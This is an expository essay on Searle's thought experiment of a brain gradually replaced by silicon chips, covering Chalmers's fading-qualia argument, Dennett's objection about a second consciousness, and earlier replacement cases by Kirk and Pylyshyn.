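# Can Consciousness Disappear Unnoticed While Behaviour Continues? Searle's Silicon Brain and Its Critics

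## What consciousness, behaviour and function mean in this question

The silicon brain is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. In its best-known form, published by the American philosopher John Searle in 1992, doctors replace a person's brain piece by piece with silicon chips, and the person's consciousness shrinks away while the body goes on talking and acting as before. The patient notices the loss but cannot say so. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) replied that if the chips keep the brain working exactly as it did, the patient could not notice the loss, because noticing it would require a change in how the brain works. He found such an unnoticed loss very hard to believe. The larger question is whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts work together.

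### Experience, and three things close to it

"Consciousness" here means experience, or phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for someone to see red, have a toothache or think about lunch. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of the toothache, qualia. Experience differs from the processing that goes with it, such as the way the eye and visual cortex distinguish wavelengths of light. The British philosopher Robert Kirk, in *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005), illustrates this difference with a court case. A cook put live prawns on a hot plate, where they writhed, which led to a charge of cruelty. Nobody disputed that the prawns had writhed, but the case collapsed because nobody could get expert advice on whether prawns feel pain. Kirk adds that someone who knew every fact about the prawns' nerves might still wonder whether there was anything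 it was like to be one.

Experience is different from being awake, since people may have vivid experiences while dreaming. It is also different from reporting an experience. Surgical patients who regain consciousness while paralysed by a muscle relaxant can feel the incision but can't tell anyone until afterwards, and a recording can play the words "I am in pain" when nobody is in pain.

Judging that one has an experience is harder to separate from having it. Someone who looks at a tomato has a red experience and may also form the judgement "I am seeing something red"; introspection is the process that produces such judgements. Philosophers disagree about what the judgement consists of. On a functional reading, to judge that one sees red is to be in an inner state that red things normally cause and that leads one to say "red" and to pick the ripe tomatoes. In that sense, a system with no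 experience could judge that it has some. Chalmers mostly uses this reading in his arguments, though he thinks his conclusions hold without it. Sepetyi (2021), in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, rejects it and holds that conscious thinking and understanding are as subjective as pain, so a being without experience could not notice or attend to anything in the full sense. Sepetyi also points out that Chalmers, answering critics in 1997, declined to say that cognitive states are nothing more than their functions, and asked readers to treat the meanings of the cognitive words in his earlier work as stipulated.

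How we understand judging matters here because noticing a loss is a kind of judging. On the functional reading, whenever a patient newly notices something, the brain's processing must have changed in some way. On Sepetyi's reading, that requirement needs a separate argument.

### What the surgeons might keep the same

A story about brain replacement has to specify what the surgeons preserve. They might preserve only outward behaviour, which covers what the person says and does and what they would say and do in other circumstances. They might also preserve functional organisation, which is the pattern of causes and effects among the brain's parts, its inputs and its outputs. Or they might preserve the physical make-up, down to the cells and molecules.

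In Chalmers's exact definition, a functional organisation consists of a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency relations. These relations fix how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' states. Nothing else about the components matters. For example, a stairwell lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs has three components, each with two states. Pressing a switch flips it, and the lamp is lit exactly when the switches are in opposite positions. The same organisation could be built with copper wire or with valves and a water wheel.

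Any physical system has many functional organisations, because one can divide it coarsely or finely. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two parts, the left and right hemispheres. Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to determine all of a system's behavioural dispositions, and thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organisation at such a grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the requirement of corresponding states, a person's sleeping twin might count as their isomorph despite not sharing their experiences.

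Functional organisation can change while behaviour stays the same. Kirk invented an example in 1974, as a sequel to Gulliver's stay in Lilliput. Scientists even smaller than the Lilliputians invade Gulliver's head and disconnect his brain from its incoming and outgoing nerves. They then read the incoming signals and send out whatever signals his brain would have sent. Zulliver, as Kirk calls the resulting being, behaves and is disposed to behave just as Gulliver would. But the scientists now produce the outputs, and their activities need not match those of Gulliver's neurons one for one. Kirk argued that Zulliver feels nothing, and he still holds that a system could behave as a conscious being does without having the internal workings that experience requires.

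A silicon functional isomorph of Gulliver would be a different case, with the same behaviour and organisation in another material. If the material were also the same, it would be a physical duplicate, which philosophers call a zombie if it has no experience. The idea predates the word's popularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of zombies mentions Keith Campbell's 1970 "imitation man", whose brain states exactly paralleled ours but who felt no pains and saw no colours.

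### Functionalism and biological naturalism

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defines functionalism as the view that mental states are functional states, definable by their causal roles. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to result from injury and to produce wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or chips. Chalmers defends the weaker principle of organisational invariance, that functional organisation fixes experience as a matter of natural law. This leaves open whether experience is something more than that organisation, so one can deny that pain is just a functional state and still expect any system with the same functional organisation as a person in pain to feel pain too. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) illustrates the practical stakes with a 2023 expert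 report, which concluded that if consciousness requires only the right causal relations, engineers could realistically build conscious AI systems in the near term.

The standard objection describes a functional isomorph of a conscious being that has no experience, a case called absent qualia. With inverted qualia, the isomorph has experiences of a different kind, such as blue where the original has red. Block imagined the population of China organised to function like a brain, and thought it would be bizarre if a group mind resulted. Searle's examples were water pipes and wind machines. Chalmers answered that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and they do. He conceded that each side here has only its intuitions. He saw gradual replacement as a way to resolve this disagreement. The story starts with someone who certainly has experience, so anyone who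 thinks the final system has none must describe how the experience disappeared.

Searle's position, biological naturalism, is that brain processes cause experience and that experience is itself a higher-level feature of the brain, somewhat as liquidity is a state that water can be in. He argued that it should be no more surprising for thought to depend on a particular biochemistry than for lactation to do so. He pointed to artificial hearts and allowed that people might one day build a conscious artificial brain, provided it had causal powers equal to those of a real one. He thought experiments would have to show which materials have those powers, but he denied that running the right program is enough to guarantee them. On this view, a chip could copy a neuron's inputs and outputs perfectly and still lack whatever in the neuron helps to produce experience.

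The phrase "whatever it is" is the weak point. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asked whether the level that mattered was whole neurons, protein molecules or atoms. He also objected that milk is a poor comparison because thought, unlike milk, is not a substance with a chemical definition. Searle replied that he had never considered thought a fluid. He admitted that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and added, fairly, that nobody else knew either. Without that knowledge, biological naturalism by itself does not settle whether a silicon brain could be conscious.

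### Two kinds of possibility

A situation is logically possible if one can describe it without contradiction, and empirically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A stone that falls upwards is logically possible but empirically impossible. Sepetyi applies this distinction to zombies, arguing that the idea of a zombie may be coherent even if the laws of nature ensure that certain physical states always bring experience with them.

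Being able to imagine something does not show that it is even logically possible. Kirk observes that people can loosely imagine that there is a greatest prime number, although provably none exists. Conversely, Chalmers remarks that a world without relativity is intelligible, but that this does not refute Einstein.

Searle's 1992 case is meant to show that experience could, as a matter of logic, disappear while behaviour continues. Chalmers agrees that it is logically possible for experience to fade in a functional isomorph, but denies that this would happen in the actual world. These two claims are compatible. The conflict begins when somebody uses Searle's story as evidence about what silicon would really do to a patient, or when Chalmers argues that the patient's horrified thoughts could not occur in a brain whose organisation has stayed the same.

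### The replacement case before 1992

In a 1974 paper, eighteen years before Searle told his story, Kirk described a similar case. A man called Dan cuts his hand, winces and says "Ouch!", then says in astonishment that he feels no pain and cannot control his complaints. Six months later he loses his sense of smell in the same way. His face still shows pleasure at roses and his voice still produces suitable comments, while Dan protests that he smells nothing. He loses another sense every six months. When only hearing remains, he manages with enormous effort to shout that he cannot see and expects to lose his hearing next. He goes to a psychiatric ward, and about six months later the doctors pronounce him cured, but his friends fear that a zombie has taken his place.

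Before Searle, Kirk's story of Dan had already described a man who loses experience one sense at a time and helplessly witnesses his own behaviour. But Dan behaves normally in every respect only at the very end, when he has no consciousness left with which to notice. Until then he can still get his protests out, so something in his brain is driving his voice in a way that nothing in a healthy man's brain does. Searle's patient cannot protest at any stage, a difference that matters for what follows. Kirk also gives no physical cause for Dan's decline, surgical or otherwise, because he used the story only to show that a zombie is a coherent idea. He has since changed his mind about that, and thinks the story relied on an unstated view of experience under which nobody could have any.

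The idea of replacing a brain part by part entered the debate in 1980, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's Chinese room argument with commentaries. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Because the man understands neither the questions nor his answers, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Pylyshyn's commentary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, used brain replacement to object to this conclusion. If integrated circuits replaced more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced, then on Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would very likely keep speaking exactly as you do now. But you would eventually stop meaning anything by it, and your words would become for you "just certain noises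 that circuits caused you to make".

Pylyshyn meant this as an embarrassing consequence of Searle's view, and he was writing about meaning, not experience. His wording is ambiguous, though. If the words become noises *for you*, somebody is still there to hear them, and that person is close to being Searle's patient. Searle did not accept the consequence as stated. He answered that he had no proof that circuit chips could not support a mind, and that whether silicon could replace part of a damaged brain was a question for experiment.

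Another commentator, the philosopher John Haugeland, imagined that a thin coating stops a Chinese speaker's neurons from firing, and that a tiny demon who knows only English stimulates each neuron as though its neighbours had fired. The woman still speaks Chinese. Haugeland concluded that her neurons had lost the powers Searle thought essential. Searle replied that they had kept their powers and only needed the demon's help, and that a "simulation" which reproduces the causes at a low enough level will reproduce the effects.

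The journal printed a second round in 1982. Steven Savitt discussed the demon in a comment, *Searle's demon and the brain simulator*, and Searle (1982) replied in *The Chinese room revisited*. Both cite Haugeland's example. Chalmers lists Savitt, Pylyshyn and Tom Cuda among the earlier writers on neural replacement, though his footnote dates Savitt's piece to 1980. Eric Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) says Chalmers drew on thought experiments by the same three. Cuda's contribution was the 1985 article *Against Neural Chauvinism*, where chauvinism is the view that a mind requires neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a 1984 paper by David Cole and Robert Foelber.

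The same encyclopedia entry combines the replacement case with the Chinese room. A man called Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one at a time. Surgeons install a radio-controlled artificial neuron beside each disabled one. Otto doesn't know that the controller is Searle in his room. When neighbouring neurons stimulate an artificial one, a light comes on, and Searle follows his program to work valves and switches that make the artificial neuron release its transmitter. The rest of Otto's nervous system carries on as before, but Searle takes over more of it as the disease spreads. The story stipulates that nobody around Otto will see any difference. The entry leaves open whether Otto himself will notice one, and if so, when and why.

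## Searle's silicon brain and what he drew from it

Searle tells his version of the replacement story from the patient's side, and it answers the question left open about Otto, because this patient notices. The story opens chapter 3 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where Searle first argues against the idea that having a mind is essentially connected to behaving in certain ways. He calls the story "something of an old chestnut", admits that he does not know who used it first, and mentions that he had told it in lectures for years and in print in 1982.

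### Three outcomes

Searle asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. Doctors implant silicon chips in your visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, and your vision returns. The deterioration spreads, and they keep adding chips until silicon has replaced your whole brain. Searle describes three possibilities for what might have happened to your mind by then.

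One possibility is that your mind is unaffected, and your thoughts, experiences and memories carry on as before. In this case the chips turn the same inputs into the same outputs as your neurons did, and they also produce the mental states that normally come between input and output.

Another possibility, which made the story famous, is that your experience shrinks as the chips go in while your behaviour stays normal. The doctors hold up a red object and ask you to describe it. You want to shout that you are going completely blind, but you hear your own voice, which you no longer control, saying "I see a red object in front of me." Searle then imagines your experience shrinking to nothing while observers still think you are fine.

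In this outcome the patient has lost visual experience and control of the body, and is aware of losing both. The patient can still hear the doctors, think about the situation and want to protest but, unlike Kirk's Dan, never manages to voice a protest. We can call this outcome the noticed version, though the noticing lasts only as long as some experience remains.

Searle offers an anatomical explanation of how this could happen. Consciousness may depend on specific regions of the brain, perhaps the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. If those regions decayed while the chips took over the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system, the patient would still be able to speak after losing whatever produces experience.

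In the remaining possibility, your mental life stays intact while your behaviour fails, until you are totally paralysed. You hear the doctors say that the chips are keeping your heart and lungs going but that you are obviously brain-dead, so they might as well unplug the system. You know they are wrong but cannot tell them. Searle points out that cutting the motor nerves would have the same effect without any chips. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can have a similar effect, leaving a patient completely paralysed but fully conscious.

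### A possibility, not a prediction

Searle claims that nobody can rule out either the intact mind or the shrinking one a priori, meaning by reasoning alone. He does not believe for a moment that the mind could really stay intact, because he finds it "empirically absurd" to suppose that anyone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons entirely in silicon. He adds that this is a factual claim, which he could not establish a priori. He does not, however, predict that a real patient's experience would shrink while the voice carried on.

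Some readers have wrongly taken Searle to predict that experience would be lost. Later writers labelled the noticed version "Searle's hypothesis", which makes it sound like a forecast, and *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) reports Searle as maintaining that the experience would gradually vanish. The mistake is easy to make, because lost experience looks like the natural result if silicon cannot do everything that neurons do and the chips keep the behaviour going anyway. But Searle does not assert that chips could keep all the behaviour going. In a 2009 interview with Paul Almond, he said that nobody could rule out in principle a machine that behaves just like a human being and has no mental life, but that building one was perhaps impossible in practice.

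Searle's confidence about silicon also varied over the years. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), an article for *Scientific American*, he wrote that, for all we know, it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), a review of a book by Chalmers, he again allowed for an artificial brain made of chips or vacuum tubes, provided that it had at least the minimum power that brains have to cause consciousness. He compared this to replacing a car's petrol engine with a diesel one, which must have at least the same power output to drive the car as fast.

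These statements are consistent with the remark about absurdity if a device could cause experience while falling well short of copying everything a neuron does. But then the difficulty of copying neurons completely in silicon gives little reason to expect the patient's experience to disappear.

### From the patient to a principle

Searle presents his inference as a conflict among three propositions, which run roughly as follows:

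1. Brains cause conscious mental phenomena.
2. There is a conceptual or logical connection between conscious mental phenomena and outward behaviour.
3. The brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to cause movement, so that a system could have either one without the other.

Searle thinks most of the philosophers he is criticising accept that brains cause consciousness but also believe that consciousness is conceptually connected to behaviour. His thought experiments are meant to persuade them that the brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to cause behaviour, so that they would have to give up the conceptual connection. He calls the result the principle of the independence of consciousness and behaviour. The patient whose experience shrinks shows that normal behaviour is not sufficient for a mind, and the paralysed patient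 shows that behaviour is not necessary for one.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third proposition, which comes close to denying the second. The claim that brains cause consciousness mostly adds an account of how consciousness could be lost while behaviour continues. The brain has a power to produce each, and an operation could spare only the power to produce behaviour. Anyone who doubts that the loss could coherently be noticed will doubt the third proposition for the same reason. Searle answers such doubters by insisting on the first-person point of view. He holds that if you ask what it would be like for you, you will find that you can imagine it.

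That test works better in the middle of the story than at the end. Most people can imagine being blind and hearing their own voice describe a red object, but nobody can imagine from the inside what it is like to have no experience, because there is nothing it is like. So readers have only Searle's description to go on for the final stage, the only one at which behaviour continues with no mind at all.

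The two halves of the principle also differ in how well they are supported. Some patients are conscious but cannot move, and few philosophers would deny this. A functionalist can easily accept it, since a state that *tends* to produce wincing is still that state when severed nerves prevent the wince. No clinical case supports the other half, that all of a person's normal behaviour could continue without any experience, and Searle bases it on what we can conceive.

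Searle's claim is about what he calls the ontology of the mental, or what it is for a mental state to exist. A pain exists only as somebody's pain, and it can exist with all its essential features whether or not it shows in behaviour. He still accepts that behaviour and consciousness are connected. Behaviour is part of how we learn about other people's minds, and he believes that consciousness does in fact help to control behaviour.

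To support the principle, Searle imagines a factory whose robots are too crude for the finer tasks on the production line. Engineers who know enough about the electrochemistry of human consciousness build new robots with a low level of consciousness, and these make finer discriminations and do a better job. The engineers can tell from their knowledge of neurophysiology that the new robots are miserable. A research group therefore sets out to design a robot that makes all the same discriminations but feels nothing, so that the unhappy ones can retire. The group succeeds by choosing hardware that it knows will not cause consciousness and giving it the same input-output functions. The two kinds of robot behave identically, but only one kind is conscious.

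This story has an advantage over the silicon brain because no patient has to notice anything. It also makes the project sound like ordinary engineering and gives the engineers a reason to remove the feeling. But Searle simply stipulates that the engineers know, independently of how the robots behave, which hardware causes consciousness. A philosopher who thinks that the right behaviour or the right organisation guarantees experience will reply that the engineers' theory must be wrong about the new robots. Searle shows that it is easy to tell a consistent story in which his view is true, but the story gives someone who doesn't already share that view little reason to adopt it.

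### What the chips copy

In the version where the patient notices his consciousness fading, Searle's chips duplicate "certain input-output functions of the brain" but not its power to produce conscious states. The body therefore says and does what the patient would have, but this doesn't determine how the chips process inputs into outputs. Each chip might do exactly the job of the neuron it replaced, making the finished brain a functional isomorph of the original. Or the chips might produce the same words by a quite different route, like the tiny scientists who operate Zulliver. Searle never specifies how much tissue one chip replaces or how the chips interact.

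Searle's story holds only inputs and outputs constant. This does not matter for his stated principle, which is about behaviour and counts against behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. But in the same discussion he draws a wider conclusion, in italics, that behaviour, functional role and causal relations are all irrelevant to the existence of conscious phenomena. By 1997 he was saying that the silicon case shows that consciousness cannot be just a matter of "behavior or functional organization". To support these wider claims, Searle would have to specify that the pattern of causes and effects inside the head stays the same too.

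Searle seems not to have seen a gap here. In his review of Chalmers, he imagined a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like a brain's structure, and he immediately credited it with "the functional organization but no consciousness". He also offered Guillain-Barré patients as a counterexample to Chalmers. In their exchange of letters, *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle 1997), Chalmers objected that his principle applies only to functionally identical beings and that these patients function differently. Searle asked what they function differently from. He wrote that, as far as their physical behaviour goes, they function exactly like unconscious people and so have the same functional organisation.

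That is a mistake by Chalmers's definition, which counts what happens inside the system as well as what the body does. A paralysed patient following the doctors' conversation lies as still as an unconscious one, but a great deal happens in the paralysed patient's brain that does not happen in the unconscious patient's.

Searle's case as he told it is compatible with organisational invariance, because the chips may have changed the brain's organisation as well as its material. If they did, Chalmers has no reason to expect experience to survive. But if the organisation stays the same, Chalmers objects that the patient could not notice the loss.

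### Dennett's second consciousness

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher and a leading defender of functionalism, found a different gap in the version where the patient notices the loss. Searle says that the underlying conscious life "was left out" in this case, which Dennett (1993), in his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, called a non sequitur. The patient hears a voice and knows that the words are not the patient's own, but it does not follow that they are nobody's. As the old consciousness dies away, a new one may be taking over the body, willing to use the patient's name, memories and skills. If so, somebody else may be sincerely reporting a red object.

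Searle cannot dismiss Dennett's suggestion by saying that silicon could never support a mind, because he already granted that a silicon consciousness is logically possible when he described the outcome where the patient's mind survives intact. Dennett only adds that this consciousness might belong to someone other than the patient. He blames the instruction to imagine everything from the first-person point of view for making this possibility easy to miss, since a reader who is imagining going blind is unlikely to ask who is speaking.

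The objection is weaker than it first looks as an attack on Searle's claim about possibility, because he needs only one coherent case of normal behaviour with no experience behind it. A second coherent case, in which the silicon does have experience, does not undermine the first. Searle can also stipulate that no new consciousness arises, and he more or less did so. In the passage about the reticular formation, which Dennett's long quotation from the chapter leaves out, Searle asks the reader to suppose that the decay continues until "there is no consciousness in the system". Selmer Bringsjord (1999), in *The zombie attack on the computational conception of mind*, also defended Searle's case while using zombies to argue against the view that the mind is a kind of computation.

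However, nothing the patient goes through supports the stipulation that no second consciousness has appeared, since the patient would have the same dreadful experience either way. The reader imagines one person's loss from the inside, and has to assume separately that nothing else in the system is conscious. Dennett's objection therefore leaves it possible that the chips feel nothing, but it shows that the patient's silent protest is not evidence for this.

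Searle does not seem to have answered the point directly. When he retold the silicon story in 1997, he did not mention a second consciousness, and he compared the resulting machine to a tape recorder that says "I find this line of poetry thrilling". Dennett complained in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* that Searle had not addressed any of his specific criticisms from 1982 until their dispute there, although that quarrel was about the Chinese room.

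The nearest thing to an answer also concerns the Chinese room. Almond suggested to Searle that a man who had memorised the whole rulebook might have a second mind that does understand Chinese. Searle called this a "desperate maneuver". He replied that the supposed second mind would have only symbols and rules for handling them, so it could not attach meaning to the symbols any more than the man could. That reply assumes that nothing in the man is relevant except a program. It does not easily apply to a skull full of chips, because Searle leaves the chips' physical powers unspecified and allows that it is logically possible for them to produce a mind.

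Dennett also accused Searle of contradicting himself. About forty pages after the silicon story, Searle suggests that consciousness evolved partly because it makes us more flexible, sensitive and creative. Dennett argued that, if so, a patient whose body still shows all that flexibility should conclude that a silicon consciousness is probably providing it. He suggested forgetfulness as one possible explanation for the clash. But Searle had asserted in a single paragraph of chapter 3 both that consciousness in fact helps to control behaviour and that it could exist without behaviour. These claims are consistent, because the first is about how creatures like us actually work and the second is about what is conceivable. Dennett's point about probability is stronger, since someone who shares Searle's view of what consciousness does for us has some reason to think that the voice coming from the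 patient's body probably belongs to a conscious being.

### How anyone could tell

Dennett's last complaint was that Searle leaves us no way to investigate any of this. The doctors cannot distinguish a patient whose mind survives from one whose mind shrinks. Only the patient could know which had happened, and a patient whose mind was shrinking could never communicate it. Not even the patient can know whether the body houses one consciousness or two.

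Searle expected empirically minded philosophers to be distressed by facts of this kind. He replied that "empirical" has two senses. It can refer to facts about the actual world or to facts that any competent observer can test, and he thought it a mistake to assume that every fact about the world can be tested in this way. For example, some birds navigate by detecting the earth's magnetic field. He argued that whether they feel anything when they do so is a fact about the world, even though standard tests cannot reveal what the feeling is like.

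Searle also thinks we have good indirect methods for telling whether something else is conscious. He is certain that his dog is conscious, and not only because of its behaviour. He can see that it has eyes, ears and skin, and that these help cause its behaviour in much the same way as his own help cause his. He is relying on the rule that similar causes have similar effects, which he imagines neurophysiologists applying more exactly. Suppose they found a feature, x, that people, monkeys and dogs have and amoebae lack, and that removing x from a human being always caused unconsciousness and restoring it always brought consciousness back. If snakes then turned out to have x and mites did not, we could reasonably infer that snakes are conscious and mites are not.

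This partly answers Dennett, since the doctors could look for x among the chips as well as listen to the patient's voice. Finding x would be good evidence that somebody was seeing the red object. Not finding it would be much harder to interpret, because a silicon brain might lack x and cause experience in some other way. Searle concedes that his method gives sufficient conditions for consciousness but not necessary ones, and that isolating the necessary ones would take a far richer theory of the brain than we can now imagine. He says he is quite confident that his table, pen and computer are unconscious, but adds that neither he nor anyone else can prove it.

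## Whether one could notice the loss and be unable to say so

If the patient notices the loss, they have thoughts that a healthy person looking at the same red object would not have. They believe "I can't see anything", want to cry out, and are amazed to hear their own voice still report seeing the object. Chalmers asked what in the brain could produce these thoughts if every chip does exactly the job of the neuron it replaced. He answered that nothing could, so a patient whose brain kept its functional organisation could not notice the loss.

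### No room for new beliefs

If experience fades while functional organisation stays the same, the patient goes on describing bright colours and seems to be badly mistaken about their own experience. Chalmers takes Searle to be offering a way to avoid this awkward result. Searle's patient correctly believes that the colours have gone, but this belief has no effect on what the body does.

Chalmers thinks he can rule this out. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

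1. Noticing the loss would bring new mental states, such as the belief that one cannot see, the desire to cry out, and amazement.
2. New states of this kind must show up somewhere in the way the system functions, though not necessarily in its behaviour.
3. A functional isomorph of the original brain functions just as the original would have done.
4. So the new states cannot arise in a functional isomorph.

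The second premise is the debatable one. Chalmers exempts only "a dualist of a very strong variety", who thinks a person's beliefs could change while the brain went on exactly as before. Searle is not that kind of dualist, since he holds that brain processes cause our mental lives. Mogensen makes the assumption explicit when setting out Chalmers's reasoning. The patient will notice nothing if noticing requires a kind of cognitive processing that cannot differ unless functional organisation differs.

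An early stage of the surgery shows why the premise is attractive. Suppose the surgeons have replaced only the visual cortex, and a doctor holds up a red object. The chips send the same signals that the old neurons would have sent, with the same timing. The remaining neurons, which the patient uses to form opinions and choose words, therefore receive the same input as they would have before the operation and respond in the same way. Before the operation, this activity went with the thought "that's red". If the patient is now thinking "I'm going blind", that thought goes with the same activity in the same cells.

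The chips are no more likely to be the source of the new thoughts. Chalmers says Searle is surely not suggesting that the silicon supports them, and in Searle's story the chips cannot produce conscious states. The remaining possibility is that the neurons and chips interact to create horrified thoughts without changing any of the signals that pass between them, an effect Chalmers calls magical.

Chalmers also points to the size of the change. In his version of the story, the subject is at a basketball game, enjoying the players' red and yellow uniforms. Chalmers can just about accept that swapping neurons for silicon might turn a few red experiences blue, but he finds it much harder to accept that the swap could turn the belief "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" A law of nature that allowed this would have to pair the same pattern of activity with contented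 thoughts in neurons and horrified thoughts in silicon. He finds such a law arbitrary, and he knows of nothing else that would make an isomorph notice the change.

### The quarrel over "notice"

Searle wrote in his March 1997 review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* for *The New York Review of Books* that the argument "just begs the question", meaning that Chalmers had assumed what he was supposed to prove. In Searle's summary, Chalmers holds that experience cannot fade in an isomorph because the contents of a mind can change only if the change is "mirrored in a change in functional organization". The quoted words are Chalmers's own, but Searle leaves out the reason Chalmers gives for the claim. Chalmers says that if so large a change in someone's beliefs were not mirrored in functional organisation, thinking would float free of the brain's workings like a disembodied mind.

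In a letter the *Review* printed in May, Chalmers (1997) complained that he could not recognise his argument in the one Searle had rebutted. He restated his basic idea that if organisational invariance is false, there can be massive changes in conscious experience that the subject can never notice. He referred readers to a page of the book for his answer to Searle's own position.

Chalmers illustrates such a change with a case he calls dancing qualia. A surgeon installs a silicon copy of one of your brain circuits beside the original, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of your brain. If the material makes a difference to experience, flipping the switch back and forth might make the apple on your desk look red, then blue, then red again. Yet you would not startle or lose your train of thought, because the rest of your brain would carry on as if nobody had touched the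 switch.

In a reply printed in the same issue as the letter, Searle objected that "notice" in Chalmers's sentence does not mean conscious noticing. According to Searle, Chalmers gives every psychological word two meanings, one for a conscious state and one for a nonconscious functional process. Chalmers has therefore shown only that the patient would produce no "noticing behavior", and the patient might still notice consciously. Anyone who assumes that conscious noticing must come with a change in functional organisation is already assuming the perfect match between experience and organisation that Chalmers set out to establish.

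Chalmers replied on his website that many mental words have a strong sense that requires consciousness and a weak sense that is neutral about it. Subliminal perception is perception only in the weak sense, while conscious perception also meets the strong one. Weak noticing may therefore be conscious too, and it includes inner states as well as behaviour. Chalmers agreed that the subject would insist that nothing had changed, which follows trivially if functional organisation stays the same. But he denied merely assuming that conscious noticing would also be absent. He had argued for this in the book, because Searle's alternative requires a bizarre and arbitrary law connecting physical states with beliefs, and he complained that Searle had not addressed the argument anywhere.

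Searle has a fair point about the one-sentence summary. In the weak sense of "notice", an isomorph would clearly never notice the change, but this is not absurd, because the patient might be consciously aware of it all along. In the strong sense, it would be very strange if massive changes always went unnoticed, but then Chalmers needs to give a reason to think they would. The summary seems convincing partly because a reader can switch from one sense to the other without realising it.

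The full argument does not depend on that slide. Chalmers says that anyone who thinks experience fades in an isomorph must accept one of two consequences. If the patient consciously notices, beliefs depend on the brain's material in an arbitrary way. If not, a rational person is hugely mistaken about their own experience. He finds both hard to believe, and he offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. Pointing out what an opponent's view implies does not beg the question. Searle could have replied that the implication was easy to accept, but neither his review nor his letter discusses the supposedly arbitrary law.

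Some of Chalmers's critics agree with him that the subject would not notice. In *Let's Dance!*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) examine the switch case using a man called Bob and a silicon copy of his whole visual cortex. To notice that an apple had turned from red to blue, Bob would have to compare its present colour with the one he remembered. They argue that remembering a colour uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it, and that these are in the cortex that has just been switched. Bob would therefore see a blue apple and remember it as blue.

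Van Heuveln and colleagues also offer a more exact argument that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Every experience, including an experience of change, goes with some physical state. Just after the switch, Bob is in the same physical state as he would be if the silicon cortex had been connected all along. In that case he would have had no change to notice, so he does not notice one now. They use this argument against Chalmers, because they think it makes the unnoticed switch unsurprising.

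Their reasoning is also awkward for Searle. The exact argument rests only on the premise that experiences go with physical states, which he accepts, and not on the premise that functional organisation fixes experience. It applies less neatly to his patient than to Bob, because the patient's loss is gradual and some of the old brain survives for most of the story. But if remembering colours does rely on the visual cortex, chips that removed the patient's colour experience would also remove the colours from the patient's memories. The patient might still know, as a fact, that tomatoes used to look different, but would have no vivid memory to compare with the present darkness.

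### People who really cannot say what they notice

The two philosophers also argued about the paralysed but conscious patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome whom Searle had described in 1992. These patients function differently from healthy people, as bats do, but Chalmers's principle does not imply that a system with a different organisation has no experience. Searle fell back on comparing them with unconscious patients, who behave in the same way. Matching behaviour was not enough by his own definition, since in the review he had described a functional organisation as a series of internal causes and effects that turns a physical input into an output. Chalmers added on his website that philosophers had moved from behaviourism to functionalism partly to deal with paralysed people and perfect actors, whose behaviour is a poor guide to what is going on inside them.

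Searle's example is still useful as a case of someone who notices something and cannot say so. The doctors' words reach the patient's ears and set off activity throughout the brain, including whatever goes with understanding, fear and the wish to protest. The nerves that should then move the muscles fail. The patient's brain activity can easily account for the patient's beliefs, and a patient who recovers can describe them.

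A functional isomorph in Searle's predicament could not report the loss even afterwards. To remember the horror, the patient would need a trace in the brain that a contented patient lacks. That trace would be a difference in the states of the brain's parts, which functional isomorphism rules out. If surgeons somehow put the neurons back in the states that matched the chips, the patient would remember an ordinary afternoon of eye tests, even if the horror had been real.

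### If the chips preserve only behaviour

Searle's story makes much more sense if the surgeons preserve only what the patient says and does, which is all his wording requires.

Suppose the surgeons disconnect the surviving neurons from the muscles used in speech and program the chips to work out what the patient would have said. They also let the visual signals to those neurons fade. The neurons can now respond as they would in anyone going blind, and their activity can support the patient's belief that they are losing their sight, their amazement at what their voice is saying, and their wish to shout. The patient cannot shout because the chips control the mouth. Their experience is much like that of someone with complete paralysis, except that a machine is speaking for them.

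Chalmers has no reason to deny that someone could notice the loss and be unable to say so. His argument relies on the isomorph having the same judgements as the original, so he says it does not show that anything that behaves like a conscious person must be conscious. A perfect actor could behave like a person without sharing that person's judgements, he says, and so could a giant lookup table, an imaginary machine that stores an output for every possible pattern of inputs. Systems like these can produce the right words by quite different mechanisms, so a person's words may not match their thoughts.

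If Searle allows the brain's inner organisation to change, he can still describe a patient who is horrified to find his consciousness fading but cannot say so. However, the case then counts only against behaviourism, not against organisational invariance.

The doctors would also have a way to investigate, which Dennett complained was missing from Searle's thought experiment. A neuroscientist who compared the surviving tissue with recordings from before the surgery would find activity that did not fit the patient's cheerful speech. The comparison might not prove that anyone was suffering, but it would give the doctors a reason to look further.

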